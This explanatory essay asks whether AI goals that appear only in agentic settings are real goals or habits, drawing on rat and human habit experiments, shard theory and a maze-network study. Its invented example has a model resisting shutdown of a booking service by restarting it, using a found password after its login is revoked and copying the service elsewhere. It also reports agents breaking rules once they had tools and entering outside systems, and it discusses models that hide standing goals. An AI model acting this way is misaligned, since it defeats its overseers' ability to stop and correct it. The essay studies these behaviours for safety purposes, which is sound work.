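# Whether goals that appear only in agentic AI contexts are real goals or context-bound habits

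## The question, with an example

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems persistently pursue an aim when they work as agents, with tools and permissions, but show no sign of it when they only converse. Researchers disagree about whether such an aim is a goal in the ordinary sense, an outcome the system steers towards, or a routine that training has built up and the agentic setting triggers. The answer affects what we should expect the system to do in untested circumstances. It also affects whether arguments about AI catastrophe apply to the system, since those arguments assume that an AI pursues its goals flexibly and against resistance. The answer depends on when the disposition becomes active and, separately, on what it leads the system to do once active.

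### Language models, training and tools

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. The network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are the model's weights, and training sets them in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. In pre-training, the model processes a vast amount of text and gradually picks up patterns that let it predict what comes next. Post-training then adapts the model to a use, for instance with examples of the answers its developers want.

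Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which a model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable. In the simplest version, the score of the whole attempt scales the change for every step in it, so a useless step in a successful attempt becomes more probable along with the useful ones. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many attempts. Training preserves whatever raised the score on the training tasks, and several different dispositions may have raised it equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

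Scores can also miss limits that a user has set. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning commonly rewards the amount or quality of work an agent has finished by the end of an attempt. Such a score may not register that the user withdrew permission to use an outside service during the attempt. In the paper's experiments, training on task reward alone made existing violations of such limits more frequent and produced new kinds, and the violations carried over to new tasks. Violations that increased the reward could become common even when the reward conflicted with the limits in only a minority of the training tasks.

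A chatbot's output is text for a person to read. An AI agent is a language model combined with software, which developers call scaffolding, that treats some of the model's output as commands. The model writes a command in an agreed format, the software runs it on a server or in a web browser, and the result is added to the model's input. This cycle repeats for as many steps as the task takes. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine which systems the commands can reach, and permissions determine what they may do there. An agentic context is a setting in which an AI acts over several steps through tools, credentials or permissions, rather than only conversing.

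A model has the same weights in both settings. Only the input and the use made of the output differ. So a disposition that appears only in agentic contexts must either be a response to something in the input (a list of tools, a server log, an assigned task) or be present in both settings but have no opportunity to appear in the other one.

### A service that stays up

The following case is invented. A company runs an online booking service, and someone asks a language model in conversation whether the owner may shut the service down. The model answers that the owner may do so at any time. Later the company gives the same model access to its servers and the task of keeping the service up. The owner's engineers then begin shutting the service down, without telling the model that its task has changed. They stop the service, and the model restarts it. They disable the restart command, and the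 model schedules a job that launches the service every minute. They revoke the model's login, and it finds a second password in a configuration file and starts a copy of the service on another machine.

Real systems have shown parts of this pattern. According to *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), two language models refused prompts when they could respond only in text, but broke the rules on the same prompts once they had tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that agents in security exercises kept trying to solve their tasks even when this took them into outside organisations' systems. It said it found no evidence that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task.

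Training on server tasks rewarded the model in the invented case for restarting what had stopped, retrying with other settings and looking for other credentials, and a failed service may now trigger those steps. This would be a habit, meaning behaviour that a cue triggers and that the agent carries out whether or not it currently values the outcome.

The model may instead have a trigger-bound goal, one that guides flexible action while some condition holds and has no influence otherwise. In that case, it restarts the program because it expects this to bring the service back, and it would do something else if that worked better. The restart is then a goal-directed action, meaning that the agent performs it because it expects an outcome it currently values. The goal plays no part in conversation. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a similar arrangement, the "if-else compromise",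 in which a system pursues one goal if some condition holds and a different goal otherwise. Its human example is a person who believes himself an altruist and in practice thinks only about his career, but becomes willing to make large sacrifices when he comes upon a child drowning in a pond. The forecast concerns an imagined future AI, and Kokotajlo and two colleagues put the chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in its behaviour at 80, 90 and 80 per cent. Shard theory also gives reason to expect conditional values, because it treats learned values as computations that steer behaviour in situations like those that reinforced them.

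On the remaining reading, the model has a standing goal that the service should run. It holds this goal in all contexts, even those where the goal has no visible effect, such as the conversation, where there is no server to act on. Human desires often persist in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or still feel the urge if she does not get one right away.

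The model's inaction in conversation is consistent with all of these interpretations, because a chatbot without a login could not act on the server whatever its goals were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

### When a goal is active and what it aims at

Suppose a firefighter cares about saving lives only while on duty. Being on duty is the goal's activation condition, meaning the circumstances in which it begins to influence behaviour. The goal's content is the state of the world it aims at, which here is that people live. That content extends well past the end of the shift, since a firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house wants that child to be alive in fifty years. The firefighter is also no less resourceful for caring only on duty, and will look for a window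 if the staircase has collapsed.

A goal's activation condition and content can vary independently. A person who always wants a tidy desk has a goal that is always active but aims at very little. In the server case, the activation condition might be an assigned task or the mere presence of server tools. The content might be that the service runs until the task ends, or that it runs indefinitely on any machine that can host it. If the content is indefinite, an hour of activity could have lasting effects, because the model could set up copies of the service that run for years after the goal is no longer active. Seeing a goal only in agentic contexts is therefore evidence about its activation condition, but very little evidence about the scope of its content.

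### What each reading predicts

If the model has a goal, the outcome it aims at helps to cause its steps, whereas if it has a routine, the cue causes them without that help. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies this causal idea as the core of one family of accounts of goals, and finds conceptual and technical problems in definitions based on behaviour. Behavioural tests may therefore not settle which reading is right, but the readings still lead to different expectations.

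| Reading | Someone cancels the task | Someone blocks a familiar route | The model returns to conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The steps continue while the cues remain | The model repeats known steps or stalls | No influence |
| Trigger-bound goal | The model stops if the goal depended on the task, and otherwise continues | The model finds a new route | No influence, even where advice could keep the service up |
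| Standing goal that the service runs | The goal remains, though the model may stop for tactical reasons | The model finds a new route | Advice leans towards keeping the service up |

Cancelling the task removes the reason to keep the service up but doesn't change the server. A model following a routine responds to what it finds on the server, so it should keep restarting the program as long as the log shows a failure. Psychologists use a related test on animals, called outcome devaluation, in which they make an outcome unwanted and check whether the behaviour that produced it declines. The test is harder to interpret for language models because the cancellation reaches them as text, which is also a cue. If many training tasks ended with such a message, stopping could itself be a routine.

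To predict how a model with a trigger-bound goal will respond to a cancellation, we need to know both what the goal is and what activates it. If the goal is to complete whatever the user has assigned, the model will stop. If the goal is to keep the service running, the model will stop when only an assigned task activates that goal, but it will carry on as resourcefully as before when access to the server is enough. A model with a standing goal might also stop if it expected to lose its access by disobeying, and it would then resume when it was safer to do so. One compliant response to a cancellation is therefore weak evidence against a standing goal.

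Blocking the usual route is a better way to tell a routine from a goal. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on two well-known arguments for AI catastrophe, gives the example of a rat trained to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. The experimenter then places the rat six steps from the lever. If the rat takes three steps and paws the air, it has learned a movement, but if it walks all six steps and presses the lever, an observer can predict its behaviour better by treating it as directed at an outcome. The essay uses "behavioural flexibility" for the capacity to get round obstacles to an end, and adds that a system can have this capacity even if its ends change from one setting to another.

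To apply this to the server, we need to know what training covered. Scheduled jobs and spare passwords are ordinary tools of system administration, and a model might have used them thousands of times in training, so the three workarounds in the invented case do not by themselves show that it has a goal. A participant in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, makes the same point about robust planning, meaning planning that still succeeds when entirely new obstacles appear. To show that a system plans robustly, we must know enough of its history to rule out that it is repeating earlier actions, and see it overcome a diverse set of new obstacles.

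Returning the model to conversation can distinguish a trigger-bound goal from a standing one if the conversation gives the model some way to affect the service. For example, the owner could ask for help planning the shutdown. A model with a standing goal should slant its advice, perhaps towards a delay or a backup that stays online. This request would be more informative than asking again whether the owner may shut the service down, because a model with a standing goal could give the same accommodating answer without setting back that goal. A model with a trigger-bound goal should give unslanted advice, and so should a model with a routine, so this test cannot tell those two apart.

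Kokotajlo compares this to a company that pursues profit, but whose staff would turn the company over to disaster relief if a disaster struck around them and people begged for help. If the company were always balancing relief against profit, it would donate to relief efforts elsewhere or plan for disasters nearby, and it does neither. Observers can therefore look for preparation outside the activation condition.

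### Why the answer matters for catastrophe

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume a system that keeps pursuing an outcome when people try to stop it. A model with only a routine could still do serious damage, but an obstacle sufficiently unlike those in training should stop it. If the model has a goal that is active only under certain conditions, such an obstacle can't be relied on to stop it while those conditions hold, and agents with servers, credentials and long tasks may spend much of their working time in them. Between periods of access, though, the model may not conceal the goal or prepare for its next chance to pursue it. A model with a standing goal could do both, so its friendly answers in conversation would be poor evidence of safety. According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, the two arguments it examines require preferences that stay the same across contexts, which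 capable, flexible behaviour does not establish. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant considers a fixed goal pursued in all contexts far more obviously dangerous than context-dependent goals. The other replies that context-dependent goals are unstable under reflection, so a highly capable system would end up with long-term goals that hold across contexts.

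## How psychologists tell a goal from a habit

Psychologists faced this uncertainty with rats long before it arose with AI agents. A hungry rat pressing a lever that delivers food seems to do so to get the food, but its movements would look the same if the lever had simply come to trigger them. Experiments usually separate these possibilities by changing something about the outcome and observing whether the behaviour changes too.

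### Two accounts of a learned response

According to the stimulus-response account, which began with the psychologist Edward Thorndike, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the animal's response to it, so that the situation later triggers the response. The animal need not expect or want the reward at that point. According to the response-outcome account, the animal learns that pressing a lever produces food, and it presses because it wants the food. Most researchers now accept that both kinds of learning occur, often in the same animal, so the question is which one controls a given response at a given moment.

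The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed behaviour: knowledge of what the action leads to and a present desire for that outcome. One test, outcome devaluation, changes how desirable the outcome is. Another, contingency degradation, changes the relation between the action and the outcome.

### Changing the outcome's value

Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, describes a standard version of outcome devaluation. Rats first learn to press a lever for grain pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, gives the rats pellets and injects them with lithium chloride, which makes them feel sick. After several rounds, they refuse the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections but on different days, so these rats get just as sick but still like the food. The experimenter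 then puts the lever back and counts how often the rats press it, without delivering any food.

The rats have no access to the lever while they are sick, so they never experience a press followed by a pellet that disgusts them. Experimenters also withhold pellets during the test, because otherwise a rat could learn then that pressing now leads to something nasty, which would weaken even a habit. A rat that presses less than the controls must therefore have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad, so its pressing was goal-directed. If it presses as much as the controls, psychologists usually conclude that the pressing was a habit.

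Practice can turn a goal-directed response into a habit. In a 1982 experiment that Steinfeld summarises, devaluing the pellets reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned about 100 of them but had no effect on rats that had earned about 500.

A drop in pressing is stronger evidence for a goal than the absence of a drop is for a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that a drop is positive evidence of goal-direction, whereas the case for a habit rests on finding no difference between two groups. Animals that were confused, or whose capacity for goal-directed control was impaired, would also show no difference. The experimenter may also have spoiled the wrong feature of the food. If a rat presses because pellets relieve hunger, it may still have that reason to press after it comes to dislike their taste.

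Researchers therefore add checks. After the main test, Steinfeld offered the rats pellets again to confirm that they still refused them, then let the lever deliver pellets to confirm that pellets no longer kept the rats pressing it. Turner and Balleine used two levers and two cues to look for direct evidence that a cue controlled the behavior, as I describe below.

### Breaking the link between action and outcome

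In contingency degradation, the food stays as attractive as before, but pressing no longer affects whether it arrives. Researchers measure this effect as ΔP, the probability of the outcome when the animal acts minus its probability when the animal does not. If a pellet arrives in 60 per cent of the intervals in which a rat presses and in none of the others, ΔP is 0.6. If the experimenter then adds free pellets in 60 per cent of the other intervals, ΔP falls to zero. A rat that was pressing to get food now has no reason to continue, but a rat pressing out of habit should carry on, because the lever and the chamber look the same as before.

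Many experiments weaken the link between action and reward without removing it, which makes the results hard to interpret. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* gives the example of a fall in ΔP from 0.6 to 0.3. If pressing has no downside, a participant who wants the reward should keep pressing at full speed as long as ΔP is above zero. Some earlier researchers counted this persistence as habit, although it may be the best strategy for getting the reward.

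### Cue-bound behaviour that aims at an outcome

Many everyday habits depend on a cue. Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, tested whether behaviour that appears only when a cue is present must be a habit. Bouton (2021) reviews the results in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. The rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. They came to press 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and 0 to 10 times a minute outside it. The researchers trained different groups for 4, 22 or 66 sessions and then made the pellets aversive.

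All the groups pressed less. After 66 sessions the rats had made about 1,054 rewarded presses, roughly three times as many as it takes to produce a habit when pressing is rewarded throughout a session. Yet their pressing, which was almost entirely confined to one cue, the tone, was still goal-directed, because they pressed in the expectation of a pellet they wanted.

The researchers then asked why the habit had failed to form. On their schedule, about half of the tones ended without a pellet, however much the rat pressed. They compared this schedule with one in which every tone brought at least one pellet, keeping the total number of rewarded presses equal. Rats developed a habit when they earned a pellet in every tone, but remained goal-directed when they earned one in only half of the tones. Later experiments with a six-second tone and a much richer rate of reward found the same pattern.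 But when the cue was the lever itself sliding into the chamber, rats developed a habit under both schedules. Bouton suggests that a lever may be so conspicuous that unrewarded trials do less to weaken its effect, but says that the difference is not fully understood.

His explanation for the main result is that an animal that can predict its reward perfectly stops attending to what it is doing, and the cue comes to trigger the action. When the reward is uncertain, the animal keeps attending to its action and therefore to the outcome. Reinforcement learning on hard tasks also rewards a language model on only some of its attempts, so one could argue by analogy that it favours goal-direction. The analogy is loose, though, because the proposed mechanism depends on how animals allocate attention, and training a network may involve nothing equivalent.

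Turner and Balleine produced both goal-directed and habitual control in the same rats. Two levers were always available, and each delivered sucrose pellets only during its own two-minute cue, a combination of sound and light. After training, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the controls, and they chose the lever that matched the current cue. This choice is the direct evidence of habit that the researchers wanted, since confused animals would not have matched levers to cues. In a second experiment, pressing earned pellets every time one cue appeared, but for the last three training sessions it earned them on only half of the other cue's appearances. The aversion then reduced pressing under the unreliable cue and had no detectable effect under the reliable one. Both responses were tied to their cues, so that fact alone could not have shown which one was the habit.

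### Habits and changes of context

There is also evidence that habits depend on their surroundings more than goal-directed actions do. Steinfeld trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, first for three sessions in one chamber, enough to produce a goal-directed action, and then for twelve sessions in a second chamber with a different floor and smell, enough to produce a habit. He then gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets in both chambers. These rats pressed at about the same rate as the controls in the second chamber, but less than the controls when they were returned to the first.

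In another experiment, Steinfeld tested half of the rats in a third chamber, which they knew but where they had never had a lever. Their pressing was goal-directed there as well, so they did not need to return to the original chamber. Bouton, who supervised this work, concludes that a habit suppresses the animal's earlier knowledge of what its action achieves without erasing it, and that the suppression is largely specific to the place where the habit formed. Surprise can also lift the suppression. In one experiment, half an hour of unexpected feeding with a different kind of pellet made a habitual response sensitive to devaluation again.

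Steinfeld's evidence is weaker than this account suggests. The analysis included 15 rats in the two-chamber experiment and 47 in the three-chamber experiment. In both, devaluation had a significant effect outside the habit chamber and no significant effect inside it. That pattern alone does not establish that the effect differed between chambers, and a direct comparison found no significant difference in either experiment. In a third experiment, rats with twelve sessions of training behaved in a goal-directed way on their first day in a new chamber but habitually on their second, which Steinfeld found difficult to explain.

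*Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* gives firmer statistical support for the general idea. Rats that had eaten their fill of one food worked less for it in the training chamber and in a chamber they associated with ordinary chow, but not in a chamber they associated with junk food. Here the effect of devaluation did differ significantly between the chambers. The setting changed what controlled the rats' pressing without changing how much they pressed overall.

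### What confinement to one context is evidence for

These experiments give some support to the inference that a behaviour confined to one context is a habit, but less than they appear to, because the researchers were not measuring whether the behaviour disappeared when the context changed. Steinfeld's rats kept pressing after they left the habit chamber, but their sensitivity to the value of the pellets changed. In an earlier experiment by Thrailkill and Bouton, moving to a new chamber reduced pressing in all the rats, including those whose pressing was goal-directed. A drop in a behaviour is therefore poor evidence of whether it was a habit or goal-directed.

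Behaviour that depends on context is a habit only if the context triggers the response directly. An animal may instead use the context to predict what its actions will achieve. In a study by Trask and Bouton that Steinfeld describes, rats in one chamber could press a lever for one kind of food and pull a chain for another, and in a second chamber each action produced the other food. The researchers then made one of the foods aversive. In each chamber, the rats avoided the action that had produced that food there. They disliked the same food in both chambers but behaved differently because they knew what each action did in each place.

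The tone in the cued-lever experiments probably worked in this way too. The rats were hungry whether or not it was playing, but they had little reason to press the lever in silence because doing so earned nothing. So these experiments show that cue-bound behaviour can serve a goal, but not that the goal switches on with the cue. In the terms used for AI agents, the rats' goal looks more like a standing goal with few opportunities to act on it than a trigger-bound goal.

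A little evidence suggests that the value of an outcome can also depend on context. *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation* describes rats that had eaten their fill of one food. Five hours later they still ate less of it, but they worked as hard for it as for another food. If they had eaten their fill in the chamber where they worked, they did work less for it. The rats' knowledge that they had eaten enough of this food seems to have influenced their work only when they were working in the place where they had eaten it.

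Confinement to one setting is only weak evidence that a behaviour is a habit, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that 80 per cent of habits and 50 per cent of goals appear in only one setting. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a behaviour confined in this way should put the chance of a habit at 62 per cent (0.8 divided by the sum of 0.8 and 0.5). Far more goals will look confined if the action only works in that setting. If 75 per cent of them do, the chance of a habit falls to 52 per cent. This applies to any aim that needs a server login, like the one in the booking example.

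### The trouble with human experiments

Results from people on these tests have been harder to interpret, even though people can follow instructions, as language models can. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks and then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, while people with three days carried on, which was the expected transition from goal to habit.

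de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the same transition in five experiments and failed each time. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, some with 2 training trials per cue and others with 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Extra training did not make people more likely to go on avoiding a shock that could no longer come. Two of the other experiments repeated Tricomi's task, again without success.

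Two further teams also found no effect of extra training, but most of their participants, after one day of training or three, did not cut back on the snack they were supposed to no longer want. The teams concluded that the task creates habits within a single day. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test, and they could have been saving it for later, trying to do well in the experiment or relieving their boredom. Average ratings of the snack had fallen, but that can happen even when many individuals feel much as they did before.

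For a cleaner test, the team replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. They analysed 107 participants, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. Training length again made no difference, and most people now responded in a goal-directed way. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who seemed habitual, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The team found the same relation when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data. They had not planned the analysis of misunderstandings or the reanalysis in advance, so both deserve somewhat less weight than the main result.

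Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe experiments in which the strength of the devaluation made a similar difference. Volunteers learned to associate symbols with red or yellow lemonade, and then worked harder for a drink when they saw its symbol. The experimenters spoiled one drink with a bad-tasting additive. When volunteers had to drink their earnings right after each block of the test, the symbol no longer made them work harder for the spoiled drink. When they could take their earnings away in bottles, the symbol's effect disappeared in the first block but returned in the second. The response looked like an automatic reaction to a cue, but it depended on how much the bad taste mattered at the time.

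None of this shows that people lack habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which the same people behaved habitually when they had to respond very fast and in a goal-directed way when they had more time. Bouton suggests that some of the failed experiments may have created habits, but that something in the procedure then made the behavior goal-directed again. But the errors that the 2026 study found all lead researchers to record goal-directed behavior as habit, because when a devaluation fails, the person is still pursuing something they want.

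Eder and Dignath also doubt that the categories are sharp. They treat the distinction as a matter of degree, according to whether an action is tied more closely to a context or to a desired outcome. A habit can also serve a wider goal. In their example, Tom drinks a beer after work without caring much about the taste, because it is part of an evening he wants to enjoy. The result of a devaluation test would then depend on which outcome the experimenter devalues, since spoiling the evening would change his behaviour but spoiling the beer's flavour might not.

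### Planning and stored values

Reinforcement learning researchers draw a related distinction between model-based and model-free systems. When a model-based system chooses an action, it predicts what each option will lead to and evaluates those consequences. A model-free system chooses using only a running value stored for each action in each situation.

For a lever that delivers a pellet on half of all presses, a model-based system calculates

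value of pressing = probability of a pellet × current value of a pellet.

If a pellet is worth 10, pressing is worth 5. Once the pellet has been paired with sickness and is worth −10, the same calculation gives −5, and the system stops pressing before it has tried the lever again. A simple model-free system updates its stored value only after a press:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value).

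Years of training may have raised the stored value of pressing the lever to 5. The sickness occurs while the lever is absent, so the value stays at 5. No food arrives during the test, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the value drops to 4.5 after one press and about 1.7 after ten. It drops at the same rate in a control system that never had the sickness. The two systems therefore press equally often, a pattern psychologists classify as a habit.

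These models do not fully match animal behaviour. Many include an arbitrator, which gives control to whichever system is, for example, making the smaller errors. Bouton doubts that existing models of this kind explain why, after equal numbers of rewarded presses, a predictable reward produces a habit and an unpredictable one does not. He also considers it an open question whether they can explain the role of context in switching between the two kinds of control.

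The labels are also easy to misapply to language models. "Model-free" can describe a training algorithm, and the common reinforcement learning algorithms for language models are model-free because they adjust the weights from scores without predicting consequences. The trained network may still choose by predicting consequences, since training could have produced that ability if it raised the score. Researchers therefore have to test the trained network to learn how it chooses.

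### Four questions for an AI agent

Researchers have begun to run versions of these tests on language-model agents. The work on animals and people suggests four questions and shows how each could mislead. The example is again the invented case in which a model keeps restarting a booking service.

**Does the behaviour change when the outcome loses its value?** An experimenter could let the model learn that every customer has moved to another site and that the old service now only sends out wrong bookings. The model then has to work out for itself that restarting the service is pointless, whereas an order to stop would give it a familiar cue. The experimenter also needs to check that the outcome has lost its value for the model, as offering the pellets again did for the rats. One way is to offer it an effortless choice between leaving the service up and leaving it down. If it still chooses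 "up", the devaluation has failed, and the experimenter can't tell from continued restarts whether they are a habit. The choice should take place in the agentic context, because a change of value learned in conversation might not carry over, just as the rats' fullness did not always carry over to the place where they worked.

**Does the behavior change when the action stops producing the outcome?** In this test, a second program would bring the service back at the same moment whether or not the model acted. A model with the goal of keeping the service running could then leave it alone. The timing has to be identical, because if restarting brought the service back even a minute sooner, the model would still have a reason to do it. Restarting should also have a small downside, such as using up one of a limited number of commands. Without one, even a goal-directed agent has no strong reason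 to give up a pointless action.

**Does it find another way when the usual route is blocked?** This question comes from early maze research, in which psychologists contrasted rats that followed a learned sequence of turns with rats that used a mental map, which allows detours the animal has never practised. In a model, a large stock of trained responses to obstacles could look like resourcefulness, so finding a way past an unfamiliar obstacle would be stronger evidence of a goal if the model also gave up the new route once the service had lost its value.

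**Does the behavior continue when the cues change but the outcome is still available?** Asking the model in conversation to help plan the shutdown, as in the earlier example, tests this. The model has to know that the owner will act on its advice. Otherwise it may do nothing for lack of an opportunity, as was probably the case for the rats that sat through the silence between tones.

This last question is about when the disposition becomes active, while the other three are about what it does once active, so those three should be tested in the setting where the behaviour appears. If the model passes all three there, any slant in its advice on the shutdown can help distinguish a standing goal from a trigger-bound one. If the restarts continue after a devaluation that demonstrably worked, after they have stopped making any difference, and when they leave the model worse off, they are probably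 a habit, even if the model can correctly explain what they were for.

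## Shard theory: values that become active in particular situations

The experiments on rats show that an action tied to a cue can still aim at an outcome. Shard theory is an account of how a learning system could come to have many such aims, each active in particular situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (not the Turner of the two-lever experiments) published it in a 2022 post called *The shard theory of human values*.

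Pope and Turner wrote mainly about people, but they expect neural networks trained by reinforcement to develop values in a similar way. Pope explained why in a 2023 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He thinks most of what a brain can do comes from learning to predict its next sensory inputs, and a comparatively small amount of learning from reward then directs that ability. A language model similarly learns to predict text first and is then trained on scores for its outputs.

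### From grabbing juice to planning for it

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. As *Shard theory is it true for humans* retells it, the baby learns to grab at the juice pouch, move around to find it and model where it might be.

At first the baby moves its arms more or less at random. When it happens to grab a pouch and juice reaches its tongue, innate circuitry releases a reward signal. The signal strengthens the computations that were active just before, including the one that led the baby to grab the pouch when it saw it. That computation is now more likely to run the next time the baby sees a pouch. At this stage it amounts to the rule "if a pouch is within reach, grab it."

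The grabbing rule doesn't work when the pouch is behind the baby. Sometimes the baby turns round, finds the pouch and drinks, and the reward strengthens the turning too. The baby also develops a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings that lets it predict what will happen. This picture soon includes pouches that are out of sight. Computations that use it can lead to juice in far more situations than the grabbing rule can, so reward strengthens them more often. Eventually the baby can think of a pouch in the next room, work out that it can get there by crawling through the door, and set off.

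Pope and Turner use the term "juice-shard" for everything that the juice rewards have built up. A shard is a learned computation, or a group of them, that steers behaviour in situations like those in which it was reinforced. The juice-shard includes both the grabbing rule and the planning. The grabbing rule may well be a habit in the psychologists' sense, since it could run whether or not the baby currently wants juice. The planning is different, because a baby who learns that the pouch next door is empty no longer has a reason to crawl there. Pope and Turner describe both as "contextually activated", so the phrase covers when a shard has influence but not whether it works by rule or by planning.

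The context that activates a shard can also be a thought. A baby who remembers the juice pouch in the next room may start toward it even though nothing around them has changed. In a system with a rich world model, a shard may therefore activate in many more situations than any list of outward cues would cover.

### How shards share control

Several shards are usually active at once. A baby sitting beside its father may see a juice pouch across the room and be drawn both to the juice and to its father's company. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as bidding. Each one raises the chance of plans like those that led to its past rewards, and may lower the chance of others. "Bidding" is a metaphor, and the simplest shards contain no information about other shards.

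The theory has no agreed formula for combining bids, but an invented one shows the idea. Suppose that the juice-shard gives J points to fetching the juice, that another shard gives C points to staying put, and that

chance of fetching the juice = 1 / (1 + e^(C − J)).

With the pouch in plain view, J might be 2 and C 1.5, which gives a chance of 62 per cent. If a cushion half hides the pouch and J falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 27 per cent. The juice-shard influences both decisions, though someone who watched one decision in each situation might conclude that the baby wanted juice only when the pouch was in plain view.

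In Pope and Turner's account, a shard's influence fades as the situation becomes less like those in which it formed, but even a weak influence can settle a close decision. A shard therefore differs somewhat from a trigger-bound goal, which has no influence outside its activation condition.

*Shard Theory*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong, adds that a large network could contain quite intelligent shards, which researchers could model as negotiating with one another. Such negotiation might explain why people sometimes act against their better judgement.

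### What the theory predicts for the server

In the invented booking-service case, training rewarded the model when a stopped service came back. According to shard theory, those rewards strengthened the computations that produced the successful attempts, including the restart command and any reasoning about why the service had failed. A server log containing an error resembles the training tasks, so it activates these computations strongly. A question in conversation about what the owner may do is more like the conversations in which training rewarded accommodating answers. The model could therefore resist shutdown while working on the server and accept it in conversation without concealing anything.

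The model could still be either following a routine or pursuing a goal. If the same three commands fixed nearly every failure in training, a simple rule would have earned as much reward as planning, but if the failures were varied, modelling the server and working out a repair would have earned more than the rule.

The theory predicts that the model will work harder to keep the service up the more the situation resembles its training tasks. It should try harder when the owner pastes an error log into the conversation than when there is no log. It should try less hard on a server with unfamiliar commands, even if it fully understands them. If training also rewarded the model for stopping when a user withdrew permission, a message that resembles those training examples should weaken its tendency to restart the service.

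If the model worked equally hard to keep the service running in all these settings, with equal opportunity and understanding in each, that would count against the theory. So would the model preparing to protect the service in a setting quite unlike those where it was rewarded. For example, when asked to plan an office move, it might slip in a step that keeps the server's power supply on. A standing goal would explain that more simply. A defender of the theory could reply that planning the move made the model think of the server, which activated the shard, but would need evidence of this from inside the network.

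### The maze-solving network

In 2023 Turner and several colleagues looked for context-dependent goals in a small maze-solving network. The network had 3.5 million weights and did not process language, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The study's advantage was that the researchers could observe the network's entire input and change its internal state directly.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that an earlier team had trained to research how AI systems competently pursue the wrong goal. At each step the network was given a picture of the maze and chose a move for a simulated mouse, and it received a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, but in the tests it could be anywhere.

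The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where it had to choose between the two. Always guessing "cheese" would have predicted its choice correctly 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using the distance from the cheese to the corner and the distance from the fork to the cheese, both in a straight line and along the path. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it pursued.

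Predictability alone doesn't establish that. An observer could use distances to predict when a commuter will stop for coffee, yet the commuter may have a single stable preference for coffee that takes only a short detour. The effect of straight-line distance is better evidence. This distance doesn't change how far the mouse has to walk, but the mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the researchers controlled for the length of the walk. The network saw the whole maze at once, so distant cheese wasn't hidden.

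Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing for this effect, which the team expected from shard theory. In an earlier post with the same title, Turner, Mini and Grietzer (2023) also describe how much the position of the cheese mattered. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the top-right corner in one maze, but would not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from that corner in another. This fits the theory, because all the network's rewards had come from cheese in that corner.

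The network's design could also explain the distance effect. The network was convolutional, meaning that each layer passes information only between neighbouring parts of the picture, and it combined the whole picture only near the end. Nearby cheese may therefore have had more influence regardless of the history of rewards.

The researchers then looked inside the network, which about halfway through produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In eleven of these, the high numbers moved when the researchers moved the cheese. To check that the network used these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced them with the corresponding channels from another maze. The mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The changes in the second case show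 that the channels also carried a little other information.

When the researchers set just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, in one channel, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The mouse was harder to steer towards places far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese redirected it more effectively than editing all eleven channels, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

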